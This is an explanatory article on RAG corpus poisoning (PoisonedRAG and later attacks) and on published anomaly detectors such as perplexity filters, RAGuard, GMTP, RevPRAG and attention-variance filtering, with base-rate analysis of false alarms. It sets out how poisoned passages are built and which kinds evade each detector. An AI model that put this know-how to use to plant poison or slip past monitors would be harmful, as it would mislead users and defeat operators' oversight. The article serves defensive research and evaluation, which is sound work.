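# Can anomaly detection catch poisoned retrieval corpora without flooding reviewers with false alarms?

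## What is a poisoned retrieval corpus, and where could a monitor look for it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that software fetches from an external document store. This store, called the retrieval corpus, may hold Wikipedia, news articles, a company's internal files or pages from the open web. Developers use RAG because a model's training data includes nothing after a certain date, and because a model produces fewer made-up claims when given the relevant text. Search engines that show an AI-written answer above their results work this way.

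The same arrangement lets anyone who can add text to the corpus put that text in front of the model and change its answers, without access to the model itself. A poisoned passage is one that an attacker places in the corpus so that the system retrieves it and changes its answer. MITRE lists this technique as *RAG Poisoning* in a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) showed that adding just five passages per question to a corpus of millions made the system give the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

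One proposed remedy is anomaly detection. A program scores how much each document or answer differs from normal ones and flags any that pass a threshold, and a person or team (the overseer) checks the flags. But a corpus can hold millions of clean passages and five poisoned ones, so even a small error rate on the clean passages gives the overseer many false alarms to read.

### One question, from corpus to answer

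Before a corpus can be searched, software splits every document into passages and runs each one through an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide covers a service that does all this automatically whenever a customer adds a file. By default, each passage is at most 800 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and shares 400 tokens with its neighbor, according to OpenAI's *vector stores* reference. A long document therefore becomes many passages, and most of its sentences appear in two of them. Anyone counting poisoned items has to decide early whether to count files or passages.

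Suppose a user asks who heads a certain company. The retriever embeds the question and scores every passage against it. Zou and colleagues write the score of passage T for question Q as S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim measures how close two embeddings are, for instance by their cosine or dot product. The k passages with the highest scores form the retrieved set, or top-k. Experiments often use a k of five or ten, but products can use more. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, which has a shutdown date of August 26, 2026, gave its GPT-4 models up to 20 passages by default. The system then puts the question and the retrieved set into a single prompt, and the model answers from that prompt, with no step that tests whether a passage is true.

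A poisoned passage has to meet two conditions. The retriever must fetch it for the target question, and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) expresses these conditions as two probabilities, the second calculated given that the attacker's passages have been retrieved. The attack's overall chance of success is roughly their product, so it is low if either probability is low. Zou and colleagues' comparisons on Natural Questions, a standard question set with answers in Wikipedia, support this. Passages that only repeated the question were retrieved almost every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to just 3% of the questions. False statements with nothing added to attract the retriever were retrieved about half the time, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 69% of the questions.

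These conditions help a defender somewhat because each limits the attacker's options. The poisoned passage has to resemble a question someone will ask, and it has to outweigh any legitimate passages retrieved with it.

### What PoisonedRAG measured

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a set of target questions and a wrong answer for each. They can add passages to the corpus but cannot read it, query the language model or alter any component. In the black-box setting, they don't know the retriever either. In the white-box setting, they have its parameters, which is realistic when an operator uses a publicly available retriever. Each poisoned passage combines two pieces of text, one for each condition.

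Zou and colleagues drew 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, with corpora of about 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. They added five poisoned passages per question, the same number of passages that the system retrieved. Their main measure, the attack success rate, is the share of target questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. It reached 97% on Natural Questions in the black-box setting and stayed near or above 90% in almost every other combination of dataset and model. Writing a passage took between one and three calls to GPT-4 on average, so the main constraint on an attacker is access to the corpus rather than money or computing power.

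The result has held up fairly well, though with somewhat lower success rates. The original scoring counts an attack as successful whenever the model's answer contains the target answer as a string. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions answers by reading them, the black-box success rates changed by at most five percentage points. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same released passages against the full Natural Questions corpus, with a different retriever and different models, and found a 79% success rate. Retrieving more passages dilutes the poison, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time with 50 passages retrieved.

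Later attacks need only one passage per question. Mohanty and colleagues list success rates of 86 to 98% for the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The scoring method matters more for these one-passage attacks. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a single PoisonedRAG passage on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several articles. Sixty answers contained the attacker's target, but a second model acting as judge found only 35 that endorsed it, with nine unclear. String matching counts an answer as a success even when it mentions the false claim to reject it, so one-passage success rates based on string matching are probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

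### What attackers plant, and in which corpora

A poisoned passage can carry a false fact, such as a made-up chief executive or a bankruptcy that never happened. It can also carry a hidden instruction that tells the model what to output regardless of the evidence. Choudhary and colleagues call the first content-poisoning and the second instruction-poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks differently, and puts the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base under indirect prompt injection, its heading for attacks that reach a model through outside data.

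The distinction matters to a monitor because an instruction looks out of place in an encyclopedia article or a product manual. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. A false fact in fluent prose looks like the text around it, so even after it is flagged, someone has to check whether it is true, which can't be done by reading the passage alone. Choudhary and colleagues think the difference is superficial, since in their experiments both kinds of poisoned text left comparably detectable traces in the model's internal workings.

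An open corpus takes text from the public, such as web pages, wikis, and user uploads. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A closed corpus, such as a firm's policy files, takes text only from people the operator has authorized, but an insider can still plant a passage. Outside text can also get in. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes an attack that sends text through email or any other application that accepts public input, and this text reaches the corpus if the organization later indexes it. For example, any customer can add text to the corpus of a support assistant that searches old customer tickets.

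### Four places to look

Researchers divide the path from document to answer in different ways. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection research, places poisoning defenses at three stages, while Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, count four, the last coming after a bad answer has appeared. The important distinction for counting alarms is which item the monitor evaluates: a document at intake, a retrieved set at retrieval, an answer during or after generation, or an incident after a complaint.

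The monitor can inspect a document at intake, as it enters the corpus. It has time to do this, and catching a poisoned document here protects every later user. But the monitor does not have the user's question, so it cannot tell which answer the document would change. Poisoned passages are also rarer here than anywhere else the monitor could look. The five aimed at one Natural Questions target made up fewer than two in every million passages.

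At retrieval, the monitor can compare each retrieved passage with the question and with the other passages while the user waits. Poison is rare across questions but can fill the results for a targeted one. In PoisonedRAG, about 96% of the passages retrieved for a target question were poisoned, while for nearly every other question none would be. When poison fills the set, the monitor has no honest passages to compare it with. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) describes a gate at this stage that can pass a passage, block it or escalate it. Only escalation uses the overseer's time, but wrongly blocking a passage also does harm, because the answer loses its best evidence, perhaps without anyone noticing.

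During or after generation, the monitor inspects the answer, the passages behind it and, where the operator has access, the model's internal activity. Choudhary and colleagues reason that if a few poisoned passages override a clean majority, they must influence the answer more than the others do, and a monitor can measure that imbalance. Their argument assumes that the attacker controls less than half of the retrieved passages and that the clean passages all support the right answer. The first assumption fails when, for example, the system retrieves five passages and all five are poisoned.

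After someone complains about a wrong answer, investigators can trace it to the passages responsible, which Tran and colleagues call traceback. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) reports that most tracing methods point to whole passages or larger units, so operators must choose between deleting too much and leaving some poison behind. False alarms are a smaller concern here because each investigation starts with a complaint. However, traceback begins only after the harm has happened, and it misses false answers that nobody questions.

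False-alarm and detection rates depend on whether they are measured by passage or by retrieved set. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean passages, and its errors are independent. A clean retrieved set of five then has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵). For a set of 20, the chance is 18.2%, which can send nearly one answer in five to the overseer. A detector that catches four of five poisoned passages has an 80% detection rate by passage, but the one it misses may be enough to change the answer.

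### Counting hits and false alarms

An invented example illustrates the standard measures. A monitor inspects 1,000 passages, of which 100 are poisoned. The base rate, or the poisoned share of inspected passages, is 10%, far above what an operator should expect in practice. The monitor gives each passage a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging.

| Threshold | Poisoned passages flagged (of 100) | Clean passages flagged (of 900) | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
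|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| High | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% |

The detection rate is the share of poisoned items that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, so it reflects how much of the overseer's reviewing is useful. Each row is an operating point, which is a threshold together with the rates that follow from it. At the low threshold, half the flags are false alarms. Moving to the high threshold spares the overseer 81 false alarms but lets 30 more poisoned passages through. If poison became rarer, precision could fall even if the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same.

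AUROC, a common measure in research papers, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It also equals the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold changes. Connecting the points from the two rows above with straight lines gives an area of about 0.93. Both rows describe the same detector, so they share this AUROC, but the overseer has 180 flags to read at one threshold and 69 at the other.

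### Unusual items and known attacks

Security software can flag items that resemble known attacks or items that differ from clean ones. The first approach checks for phrases typical of injected instructions, exact copies of passages from earlier incidents, or features that a classifier has learned from labeled examples of poison. It can be precise about attacks that resemble its examples but is weak against others. Anomaly detection is the second approach. It flags items that lie far from the clean ones and needs no examples of the attack.

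Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. One detector that Kumar and Sahaym tested sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of perplexity scores for clean retrieved passages, so about 1% of similar clean passages will exceed it. The operator can therefore choose a false-positive rate in advance, provided that the sample used to set the threshold contains no poison and later documents resemble it. The operator can't choose the detection rate this way, because it depends on how strange the attacker's text is. An honest report in an unfamiliar format may also score high. Kumar and Sahaym note that some attacks present the falsehood as a correction of older information, which makes them read like honest updates.

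## How do the published detectors work?

Published detectors use three kinds of evidence: the wording of a passage, the position of its embedding relative to others, and the activity inside the language model as it answers. The kind of evidence determines when a detector can run. A perplexity score needs only the passage, so an operator can compute it when the passage is added to the corpus, while attention scores aren't available until the model starts to answer. Most of these detectors delete the passages they flag and let the model answer from the rest. If someone wanted to check those decisions, each flag would become an alarm to review.

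### Wording

A perplexity filter runs each passage through a language model, which gives every word a probability based on the words before it. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, write the score of a passage R as

f(R) = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(rᵢ | r₀:ᵢ₋₁),

where |R| is the number of words and p(rᵢ | r₀:ᵢ₋₁) is the probability of word i given the earlier ones. This is the average surprise per word. Perplexity in the strict sense is the exponential of this average, which ranks passages in the same order. A word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the sum and a word with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, so a few out-of-place words can noticeably raise the score of a short passage. The operator usually sets the threshold at a high percentile of the scores of clean passages.

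Poisoned text should stand out when the attacker has used software to tune its wording for the retriever, because tuning tends to leave strings of words that nobody would write. There is much less reason to expect a fluent false paragraph written by a language model to stand out.

Test results for perplexity filters vary accordingly. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared their detector with a perplexity filter. The filter removed at least 99.6% of the retrieved PoisonedRAG passages on three datasets, but only 21 to 62% of those from AdvDecoding, an attack that uses a language model to keep the tuned wording natural. Cheng and colleagues also tested tuned PoisonedRAG passages, and their perplexity filter missed 41% of them on Natural Questions. That is hard to reconcile with Kim, Kim and colleagues' PoisonedRAG result, although different thresholds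 or scoring models could explain the gap. Choudhary and colleagues tried a cruder rule that drops the passage with the highest perplexity from each retrieved set of ten. It didn't help against fluent passages written by a GPT-4 model. On multiple-choice news questions answered by the Mistral-7B model, the attack succeeded 31.6% of the time with the filter and 30.0% without it.

RAGuard, the detector that Cheng and colleagues propose, scores the two halves of a passage separately. PoisonedRAG passages combine two pieces of text, so their halves may differ in style, while clean passages are usually more uniform. Suppose the halves of a poisoned passage score 6.1 and 3.0. Their average of 4.55 may be ordinary, but the difference of 3.1 stands out if the halves of nearly all clean passages score within 1.2 of each other.

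RAGuard first retrieves three times the usual number of passages, 15 instead of five, so that clean ones are available to replace any it removes. It then applies three tests to each passage:

- The difference test subtracts the second half's score from the first's and flags the passage if the result is below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile.
- The maximum test takes the higher of the two scores and flags it above the 97.5th percentile. This catches passages in which both halves are garbled and the difference is therefore small.
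- The similarity test compares the embeddings of the passage and the question, and flags a similarity above the 97.5th percentile, since an attacker may have made the passage resemble the question too closely.

The percentiles come from 1,000 passages drawn at random from the corpus. A passage that fails even one test is removed, and the five most relevant passages that remain go to the model.

The thresholds roughly limit the false-alarm rate. The difference test is set to flag 5% of the sample and the other two tests 2.5% each, so at most 10% of clean passages should fail at least one test if they resemble the sample. Cheng and colleagues report false-positive rates from 1.9% to 9.9%, which is consistent with that limit. However, the retriever picks the 15 passages most similar to the question out of millions, so nearly all of them should exceed the 97.5th percentile of similarity for random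 passages and fail the similarity test. The low reported rates suggest that the reference similarities came from passages already matched to a question.

RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's poisoned passages on Natural Questions, 5.9% on HotpotQA and 7.6% on MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions. Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee of answer accuracy, which relies on multiplying the miss rates of the three tests. If each test missed 30% of the poison independently of the others, 2.7% would pass all three (0.3³). But the difference and maximum tests use the same two numbers, so a passage that is fluent throughout will probably pass both. If all three tests missed the same passages, 30% would get through. RAGuard also needs enough clean passages on the topic. Most of the Natural Questions targets had five or fewer, and answers got worse once the attacker planted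 more than seven passages per question.

GMTP, which stands for gradient-based masked token probability, concentrates on the words that caused the retriever to pick a passage. For each token t in a retrieved passage d, it calculates

g_t = ‖∇_{e_t} Sim(E_Q(q), E_D(d))‖₂,

where e_t is the token's embedding, q is the question, and E_Q and E_D are the encoders for questions and passages. The value g_t measures how strongly a small change to that token would change the passage's similarity to the question. GMTP keeps tokens with above-average values, up to a maximum of ten. It hides each one in turn and uses BERT, a small language model trained to fill in blanks, to estimate the probability of the original token. The average of the five lowest probabilities is the passage's P-score. A word inserted only to attract the retriever is hard to guess from the words around it, so poisoned passages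 should have very low P-scores.

The threshold τ is λ times the average P-score of 1,000 passages known to be relevant to their questions, with λ set to 0.1 by default. In the GMTP tests on Natural Questions, relevant clean passages averaged about 30%, which would put the threshold near 3%, while poisoned passages averaged 0.03% or less. But because τ is a fraction of an average and not a percentile, it doesn't fix the share of clean passages that fall below it. Clean passages can also depend on rare words, such as drug names or surnames, and Kim and colleagues found that this hurt retrieval when the score relied on too few tokens. They measured the harm to clean passages by ranking quality, not by a false-positive rate.

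With a retriever called DPR, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned passages in each of three attacks on each of three datasets, and with a retriever that compares texts token by token, at least 95.7%. It needs the retriever's parameters to compute the gradients, which an operator running an open retriever has but a customer of a hosted service may not. More importantly, it relies on attackers tuning the wording of their passages for the retriever. Kim and colleagues did not test naturally written falsehoods and expect that GMTP may struggle with them, though they point out that an attacker who skips the tuning can't be sure the passage will be retrieved. But in the PoisonedRAG experiments, false statements with nothing added for the retriever still succeeded on most questions.

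### Embeddings and similarity

The simplest embedding test flags passages whose embeddings are unusually long, as measured by the ℓ2-norm. Its performance depends heavily on the retriever. In the GMTP comparison, it performed well with Contriever but removed less than 2% of the PoisonedRAG passages with DPR. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, also found that it worked with Contriever, and suggest this may be because Contriever gives longer texts longer embeddings. The test may therefore have been detecting passage length.

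Xian and colleagues propose a better measure of distance, developed on medical questions. They started from the observation that when a retriever embeds a question followed by unrelated text, the added text moves the embedding mostly at right angles to the question's own embedding, so the similarity to the question hardly drops. Clean passages are much less similar to the question, so poisoned passages occupy a region that clean ones rarely reach. With Contriever, the embeddings of clean retrieved passages were about 70 degrees from the question's, and their inner product with the question was 15 to 28% of the question's inner product with itself.

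Their score for a passage with embedding X is

s(X) = (X − μ)ᵀ Σ_β⁻¹ (X − μ),

where μ is the mean embedding of a set of clean passages and Σ_β describes how those passages vary. This is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where clean passages vary little. Imagine embeddings with just two dimensions, in which clean passages have a variance of 4 along the first and 0.01 along the second. A passage two units from the mean along the first dimension scores 2²/4 = 1. One that is two units away along the second scores 2²/0.01 = 400, though ordinary distance would treat the two as equally unusual.

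Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and estimates of so many variances from a limited sample are unstable. Xian and colleagues therefore mix S, the covariance measured on the clean sample, with a covariance that has equal variance in every direction. Their formula is Σ_β = (1 − β)S + (β/d)Tr(S)I, where d is the number of dimensions, Tr(S) is the total variance and I is the identity matrix. They choose β, which controls the mix, by cross-validation.

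The threshold is the 95th percentile of the clean sample's scores, so it falsely flags about 5% of similar clean documents. The score detected nearly all of the paper's own medical poison in almost every combination of corpus, retriever and question set, and it filtered out more than 95% of PoisonedRAG passages. It can run at intake because it needs no input from the user. But the clean sample must be documents associated with the questions the operator wants to protect, so the operator has to guess what an attacker will target. That is easier for a hospital protecting drug-dosage questions than for a general search engine.

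A monitor can also use the similarity scores that the retriever already computes. Two candidate signals are the gap between the top two scores and the spread of scores across the retrieved set. In an invented example, one poisoned passage scores 0.91 and four clean ones score 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, giving a gap of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.13. If all five passages are poisoned, the scores might be 0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.89, with a gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation below 0.01. A threshold that flags large gaps catches the first set but misses the second, so a monitor would have to flag both unusually wide and unusually narrow spreads. Clean passages can also produce both patterns. One page may answer the question directly while the rest only mention the topic, or five newspapers may have printed the same agency report.

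Clustering methods look for passages that are too similar to one another. Several passages that push the same false answer to one question tend to share wording, while honest passages on the subject usually have different authors and purposes. TrustRAG, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies K-means clustering to the embeddings of the retrieved passages, sorting them into a fixed number of groups by similarity. It removes passages from a group that exceeds a cutoff for density and overlap, measured by cosine similarity between embeddings and by ROUGE, which scores shared wording. It then compares the remaining passages with what the language model already knows. This step assumes that the model has some knowledge of the topic, which is least likely for recent or private information. In the GMTP comparison, TrustRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from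 80% to 11.5%, but in other tests it also removed many clean passages.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned, then selects that many to remove. For questions that one passage can answer, it sorts the passages' embeddings into two clusters by repeatedly merging the closest groups. It also finds the five words in the set that rank highest by TF-IDF, which favors words that are frequent in a passage but less common across passages. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of those words, the estimate is the size of the larger cluster; otherwise, it is the size of the smaller one. For questions that require several passages, RAGDefender counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others both exceed the corresponding values for the whole set.

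The second stage uses the estimate, N, to list the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if N is 1. Each passage's score is the sum of its squared similarities in the listed pairs, and RAGDefender removes the N passages with the highest scores. For example, suppose three of five passages are poisoned and have a similarity of 0.97 to one another, while no other pair is above 0.4. With N = 3, the list contains the three pairs of poisoned passages. Each poisoned passage appears in two pairs and scores 2 × 0.97² ≈ 1.88, while the two clean passages score zero.

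The main advantage of this calculation is that it works even when most passages are poisoned. It relies on poisoned passages being more alike than clean ones, and on MS MARCO they were, with an average similarity of 0.976 against 0.309. With 20 poisoned passages and five clean ones per question on Natural Questions, RAGDefender detected 94% of the poison and reduced the attack success rate against Google's Gemini model from 89% to 2%. In the same setting, it estimated an average of 21.4 poisoned passages per question. If these averages come from the same runs, RAGDefender removed about 18.8 poisoned passages and 2.6 of the five clean ones per question.

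The clustering method also matters. When Kim and colleagues replaced RAGDefender's method with K-means, the average attack success rate rose from 6% to 16%. They suggest that K-means does poorly because it assumes round clusters. They concede they have no proof that poisoned passages always cluster tightly, and a single poisoned passage has no others to cluster with. In their one test of that case, on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 20% of the time, the same as when poisoned and clean passages were equal in number.

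RAGDefender has no adjustable threshold, which makes it hard to use as an alarm. Its method for single-passage questions splits the retrieved passages into two clusters, each with at least one passage, so as the formula is written, it flags something in every set, clean or not. With five clean passages, it wrongly flags at least 20% of passages and 100% of sets. Dropping a spare passage does little damage, and Kim and colleagues report an accuracy loss of no more than 2% when there is no attack. But a reviewer who was alerted to each removal would get an alert for every single-passage question.

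### Activity inside the model

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) classifies the answer instead of the passages. Its detector uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. It records them at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the question and retrieved text but before it has written anything. Tan and colleagues reasoned that these activations would differ depending on whether the model was about to repeat an attacker's answer or give a correct one. When they plotted average activations for two models on Natural Questions, the two kinds of answer formed visibly separate groups.

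To build the detector, they attacked a RAG system themselves and collected activations from two kinds of case: correct answers based on accurate passages, and attacker-chosen answers based on poisoned ones. They rescaled the values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then trained a neural network to turn each set of activations into a shorter embedding. Training used groups of three examples: an anchor a, an example p of the same kind, and an example n of the other kind. The network minimizes

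L = max(Dist(a, p) − Dist(a, n) + margin, 0),

which is zero once the anchor is closer to its own kind than to the other by at least the margin. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG embeds its activations, finds the nearest of 100 labeled reference examples and copies that example's label.

RevPRAG's main result is a detection rate of 98% with a false-positive rate of about 1%. The detection rate stayed between 96.1% and 99.9% across the main tests, but the false-positive rate varied more, from 0.1% to 7.5%, depending on the dataset, the retriever and the language model. RevPRAG did about as well with one poisoned passage among five as with five, so it doesn't need most of the passages to be clean. However, its nearest-example rule has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who gets too many alarms would have to change the reference examples or replace the rule.

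RevPRAG learns from labeled attacks, which makes it closer to a classifier for known poison than to an anomaly detector. Neither of its two training classes includes the wrong answers that a RAG system commonly gives without any poison, because the retriever finds the wrong page or the model misreads it. Tan and colleagues report the false-positive rate as the share of correct answers that RevPRAG flags, so it doesn't count these errors. If the errors produce activations similar to those of poisoned answers, which seems plausible when both follow from misleading passages, the alarm rate in use would be higher. A flag also doesn't identify the passage responsible, so the reviewer has to find it. RevPRAG needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online service generally don't share. Tan and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that the providers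 run the detector.

The Attention-Variance Filter, from Choudhary and colleagues, looks for passages with too much influence on the answer. As a language model writes each token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, and these roughly indicate which ones it is drawing on. Let A[i, j] be the attention from answer token i to input token j, averaged over all of the model's layers and attention heads (the parallel units within each layer that compute these weights). For a passage z_t and an answer of l tokens, the filter computes

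Score_α(z_t, A) = Σᵢ₌₁ˡ Σ_{xⱼ ∈ Top_α(z_t)} A[i, j],

where Top_α(z_t) contains the α tokens in the passage that receive the most attention. It then divides by the total for all k retrieved passages:

NormScore_α(z_t, z⁽ᵏ⁾, A) = Score_α(z_t, A) / Σₛ₌₁ᵏ Score_α(z_s, A).

This is the normalized passage attention score, which Choudhary and colleagues express as a percentage. They tried α values of 5, 10 and infinity, where infinity counts every token. A small α keeps a long passage from scoring high just because it has more words.

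In a clean set where every passage is relevant, the scores should be fairly even. A lone poisoned passage that determines the answer scores far higher than the others, usually because it contains the words of the false answer. If the variance of the scores exceeds a threshold δ, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and recalculates with the rest. It stops when the variance falls to δ or when it has removed the maximum fraction of passages the operator allows. Models give slightly more attention to text near the end of a prompt, so the filter sorts the passages by score before it starts.

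To set δ, Choudhary and colleagues measured the variance in clean retrieved sets and took the mean plus one standard deviation. If clean variances followed a bell curve, about 16% of clean sets would exceed this threshold. In their tests, an average of 24% of clean sets lost a passage. They chose a low threshold because they judged that dropping a good passage usually matters less than keeping a bad one.

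An example with invented numbers shows what the rule can and cannot distinguish. Suppose the variance in an operator's clean five-passage sets has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 10, so the threshold δ is 14 + 10 = 24. For one answer, the five passages have attention totals of 0.6, 0.5, 2.4, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 5.0. Dividing each by 5.0 gives shares of 12%, 10%, 48%, 14% and 16%. An even share would be 20%, so the variance is (8² + 10² + 28² + 6² + 4²)/5 = 200. This is far above 24, so the filter removes the third passage. If the other four keep the same relative attention, their shares become 23%, 19%, 27% and 31%, with a variance of about 18, and the filter stops.

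| Retrieved set | Attention shares (%) | Variance | Result at δ = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clean passages that all support the answer | 22, 19, 21, 18, 20 | 2 | Passes |
| One poisoned passage, four clean | 12, 10, 48, 14, 16 | 200 | Filter removes the poison |
| Five clean passages, only one with the answer | 12, 10, 48, 14, 16 | 200 | Filter removes the answer |
| Five poisoned passages | 21, 20, 19, 22, 18 | 2 | Passes |

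The second and third sets have identical shares, so no choice of δ can separate them. Choudhary and colleagues exclude the last two rows by assuming that at least two clean passages support the correct answer and that poisoned passages are in the minority. Their tests usually place one poisoned passage in a set of ten.

The published variance threshold, δ = 26.2, applies to sets of ten passages. If nine passages receive equal attention, the tenth must receive about 25% of the total to reach the threshold, or two and a half times an even share. In a set of five, one passage would reach it at about 30%, or one and a half times an even share. An operator who retrieves five passages therefore has to measure δ again.

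The filter's best-known figure is an average identification rate of 0.78, with a range of 0.41 to 0.99 across models, datasets and attacks. Choudhary and colleagues gave the detector two retrieved sets for the same question, one clean and one poisoned, and counted how often the poisoned set had the higher variance. Guessing would score 0.5. The test included only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system. A monitor in use has no clean version of the set for comparison, so 0.78 isn't the detection rate an operator would get with a threshold. A more relevant result is that, at δ = 26.2, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of the successful attacks.

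The filter also assumes that the attack targets the answer's content. Choudhary and colleagues haven't tested it against poison that changes a response's style or extracts private data, where there may be no false answer to draw the model's attention. Access to the model's internals is less of an obstacle than it is for RevPRAG. To protect GPT-4o, whose attention weights OpenAI doesn't expose, Choudhary and colleagues ran the same passages through Mistral-7B and used its attention instead. On multiple-choice news questions, this reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 25% to 7–10%, depending on α.

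## Why are most alarms false when attacks are rare?

In the invented example of 1,000 passages, one passage in ten was poisoned, and 87% of the flags at the high threshold were correct. If only one in a thousand were poisoned, fewer than 6% of the flags would be correct at the same detection rate of 60% and false-positive rate of 1%.

The calculation is short. Let D be the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and b the base rate. Among N inspected items, bN are poisoned, and the detector flags D × bN of them. It also flags F × (1 − b)N of the clean ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

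precision = Db / (Db + F(1 − b)).

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives a version that is easier to reason with:

true alarms / false alarms = (D / F) × (b / (1 − b)).

The first factor, D/F, describes the detector at its chosen threshold, and the second describes only the material it inspects. D/F is 60 in the example, so with one poisoned passage for every nine clean ones, there are 60/9, or about 6.7, true alarms for each false one. With one poisoned passage for every 999 clean ones, that ratio falls to about 0.06.

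The detection rate D can't exceed 1, so an operator who already catches 60% of the poison can raise the ratio of real to false alarms by at most two thirds through better detection. The gain from lowering the false-positive rate F has no such limit, and cutting F to a hundredth of its value multiplies the ratio by 100. For half of all alarms to be real, F must equal Db/(1 − b), where b is the base rate of attacks. When attacks are rare, this is almost exactly D × b, so the false-positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate.

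People tend to overlook how rare a condition is when they interpret a positive test, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson introduced it to intrusion detection, the field that looks for attacks in computer and network records, with a medical example. In it, a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick.

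### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson applied the base-rate fallacy to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and expanded the argument a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The 1999 paper describes a hypothetical site with a few dozen computers and a couple of dozen users. The computers write about a million audit records a day, which log what users and programs do. Attackers attempt one or two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, an average taken from an earlier study of attacks on Sun workstations. At two intrusions a day, 20 records in a million belong to an attack, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

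Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of these events are intrusions. The table applies the formula to these events. He considered a 70% detection rate more realistic than 100%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
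| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, improving detection from the rate in the last column to the rate in the column before it raises precision by nine percentage points. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises precision from 12% to 58%, even though the detector catches no more intrusions. This is why Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can do.

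Axelsson's target false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 also depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties, and Axelsson assumed that this officer would stop taking the alarms seriously if about half of them were false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggested that people might lose trust at an even lower share. An officer who could tolerate nine false alarms for each real one could accept a false-positive rate near 1 in 10,000.

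Limiting the number of false alarms keeps the workload manageable, but it doesn't ensure that any given alarm is likely to be real. Suppose a site can handle 100 false alarms a day. In the table, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 meets that limit, yet at most two of the roughly 102 daily alarms would be real.

The share of unflagged events that are harmless also doesn't show whether a detector catches anything. In Axelsson's scenario, that share is more than 99.99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would still achieve 99.998%, because 99.998% of all events are harmless.

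Axelsson compared his target with published test results and found that several systems, including all those that used anomaly detection, had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. He estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. Some other systems came close to the target, including one that looked for known attack patterns and performed best in a large evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson questioned how well that result would carry over to real sites, partly because the evaluation used simulated traffic.

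### What the result depends on

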